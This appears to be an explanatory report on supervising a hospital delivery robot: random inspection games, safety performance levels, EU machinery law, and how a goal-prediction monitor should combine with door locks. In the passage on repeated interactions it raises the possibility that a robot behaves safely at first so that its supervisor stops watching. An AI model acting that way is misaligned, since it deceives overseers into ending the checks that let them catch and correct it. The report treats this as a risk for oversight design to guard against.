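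These are the payoffs for a supervisor who objects to the shared tray. Higher numbers are better, and the robot's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Robot's plan | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor watches the delivery | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tray | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.5 | −13.54, −20 |
| Two trips | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, meaning the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If the supervisor always checks, the robot does better making two trips. The supervisor then has no reason to check. But without checks, the robot does better using the shared tray, which makes checking worthwhile again.

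Sengupta and colleagues propose that the supervisor check the robot at random, just often enough that it gains nothing by using the shared tray. If the supervisor checks a share *c* of the plans and never watches a delivery, the robot's average payoff from the shared tray is −13.54 − 10*c*. This falls below −17.80 once *c* exceeds 42.6%, a limit they call a trust boundary. At the boundary, the supervisor's average cost is about 0.40, compared with 0.95 for checking every plan. The supervisor could instead deter the robot by watching only about 33% of deliveries, but the cost would be 2.6 because each delivery takes so long to watch.

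They also asked 32 engineering students to divide an hour between monitoring a simulated robot and marking exams for money. The best choice was to monitor for just under 20 minutes. On the first of five attempts, five students came close to this, 18 monitored too much, and nine monitored too little and lost money when the robot chose the risky plan. Most got closer with practice. The students had little to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how nurses would divide their attention when patients are at risk.

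Deterrence works only if the robot's choices depend on the chance of a check. A frozen controller that has learned to follow green signs will follow them at the same rate however often anyone looks, so checking it is useful only for what the check detects. With the invented figures used for the stopping rule, a glance at a camera is worthwhile after an alarm but not on every trip. If the robot heads for the treatment room on 1 trip in 10,000, a glance can prevent at most 0.1 stops' worth of harm on an average trip, which is half the burden of the glance itself.

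Goal prediction can thus make supervision affordable by showing staff which trips to check. But if staff look only after alarms, they will never learn about the deviations that the monitor misses, so the hospital should keep some random checks even at a loss. Sengupta and colleagues also raise the possibility that, over repeated interactions, a robot could behave safely at first so that its supervisor stops watching. A long clean record from such a robot would not be a good reason to end the checks.

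### What a safety function must show

Engineers hold the parts of a machine that protect people to a much higher standard. A safety function is a control function whose failure can immediately increase the risk, such as the scanner circuit that cuts the delivery robot's motors. ISO 13849-1, the standard for such control systems, grades them by performance level, from a to e. Level d requires, on average, less than one dangerous failure per million hours, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to protect anyone.

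The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, required level d for almost every safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and gives each safety function its own default level. Level d is the default for a protective stop and for limiting the robot to a reduced speed, while an emergency stop has the weaker default of level c. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b. A designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, the new edition also accepts equivalents from another standard, including a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours.

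The delivery robot appears to fall outside these rules, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. Level d is still a useful benchmark for the amount of evidence that protection requires.

Testing alone can hardly provide that evidence. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a test is

P(no failures) = exp(−failure rate × hours)

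For a rate of one per million hours, this falls to 5% after about 3 million hours. A hospital would therefore have to run the function for that long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets level d. This would take one robot about 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in 125 days, but only if they had identical software and similar surroundings. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

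Manufacturers avoid such tests by calculating a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its switches, relays and processors, taking into account duplicate channels and automatic fault checks. This works because similar relays wear out in similar ways. But a goal recogniser can miss a dangerous goal even when every component is working, and it will do so again whenever the same circumstances recur. Its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances arise, which component tables don't include. Adding a second copy of the same network would not help, since both copies would make the same mistake.

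Suppose the robot makes five trips an hour and heads for the treatment room on 1 in 10,000 of them, or once every 2,000 hours. A monitor that misses 1% of these treatment-room trips would miss five per million hours. To get below one per million hours, it would have to miss fewer than 0.2%, and showing this would take about 1,500 staged trips without a miss. The comparison with level d is rough because performance levels count failures of the function, not missed events. Even so, 99% detection, which would be excellent for a goal recogniser, is modest for a device that people's safety depends on.

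### European law on learned safety functions

The EU Machinery Regulation writes this difference in standards into law. Besides keeping self-evolving machines within their defined task and movement space, it requires outside assessment of some learned components. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an independent, government-approved organisation. The legal category covers components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and it is disputed whether that term includes a frozen network. A manufacturer that assumed it does not would be taking a considerable risk.

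The Regulation is still due to apply from 20 January 2027, but its relationship with the EU's AI Act has changed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, accordingly describes the Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines.

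That leaves about eighteen months in which the Regulation applies without the added AI requirements. The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the wait a "limbo" and argues that voluntary standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime. The concern is reasonable, although the Regulation's own safety requirements and outside assessments will apply throughout.

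The amended AI Act also clarifies what counts as a safety component. According to Mondaq, the term covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI systems whose failure could endanger people. It excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience. A supplier would be taking a risk by describing a goal monitor as a scheduling aid if the hospital unlocked doors based on its predictions.

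### An extra warning or a reason to relax protection

The hospital can keep the treatment-room door locked and use goal prediction as an extra warning, or it can lock the door only when the monitor predicts that the robot is heading there. Suppose the lock fails to keep the robot out 1 time in 1,000, independently of whether the monitor fails. The table shows how often a robot heading for the treatment room would get in.

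| Arrangement | Monitor detects 99% | Monitor detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Door always locked, no monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Door always locked, monitor also stops the robot | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Door locked only after an alarm | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 2 |

If the door is always locked, even a poor monitor halves the number of entries, and a useless one leaves the hospital no worse protected than before. The hospital can therefore install the monitor before anyone knows its true detection rate. If the door locks only when the monitor raises an alarm, entries are eleven times as common as with the lock alone, even with the good monitor, and an error in the estimated detection rate leads directly to harm.

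The argument for relaxing protective measures is that they can cause problems themselves. At 250 millimetres per second, the maximum that the new ISO 10218 sets for reduced speed, the robot would take two minutes to travel the 30 metres of service passage, compared with 20 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. A late medicine can harm a patient, and a locked door can delay a doctor. Staff may also wedge open a door that gets in their way too often, which protects people less than locking it only when needed. An extra warning solves none of these problems and adds false alarms. If goal prediction never allows a robot to go faster or a door to stay open, there is much less reason to develop dynamic risk assessment.

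This argument is strongest where something else limits the harm from a wrong prediction. The hospital could let the robot speed up in an empty corridor when its goal appears to be the pharmacy, if the scanner can still stop it in time at the higher speed. The hospital could also unlock the treatment room when a simple sensor confirms that nobody is inside, which doesn't require a goal prediction. The argument is weakest for the treatment-room door during a procedure, because the patient would have no other protection if the prediction missed the robot's goal.

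Relaxing protection may also change who is legally responsible. *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports guidance from the country's labour inspectorate that anyone who substantially modifies a machine by changing its use or its degree of danger becomes its manufacturer under the Regulation. They must then repeat the safety documentation and CE marking. A hospital that removed a robot's speed limit because its monitor seemed reliable could become the robot's manufacturer in this way.

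After a year without an incident, staff may lock the door less carefully, without ever deciding to, because they expect the monitor to warn them. Huang and Kwiatkowska call trust above the appropriate level "overtrust", and cite a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot as an example. The hospital should therefore test the lock as often as it did before it had the monitor. It should also keep the lock and monitor physically separate, since a shared power supply or network connection could disable both and invalidate the 1 in 100,000 figure in the table.

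A hospital should let its monitor's predictions add protections but not remove them until it has measured how often the monitor misses dangerous goals. It can use a prediction to slow the robot, call a nurse or lock another door, as long as somebody has checked that the response won't trap a person or block a bed. A long record of trips without incident isn't enough to justify letting predictions remove protections, because most of those trips never tested whether the monitor would recognise a dangerous goal.
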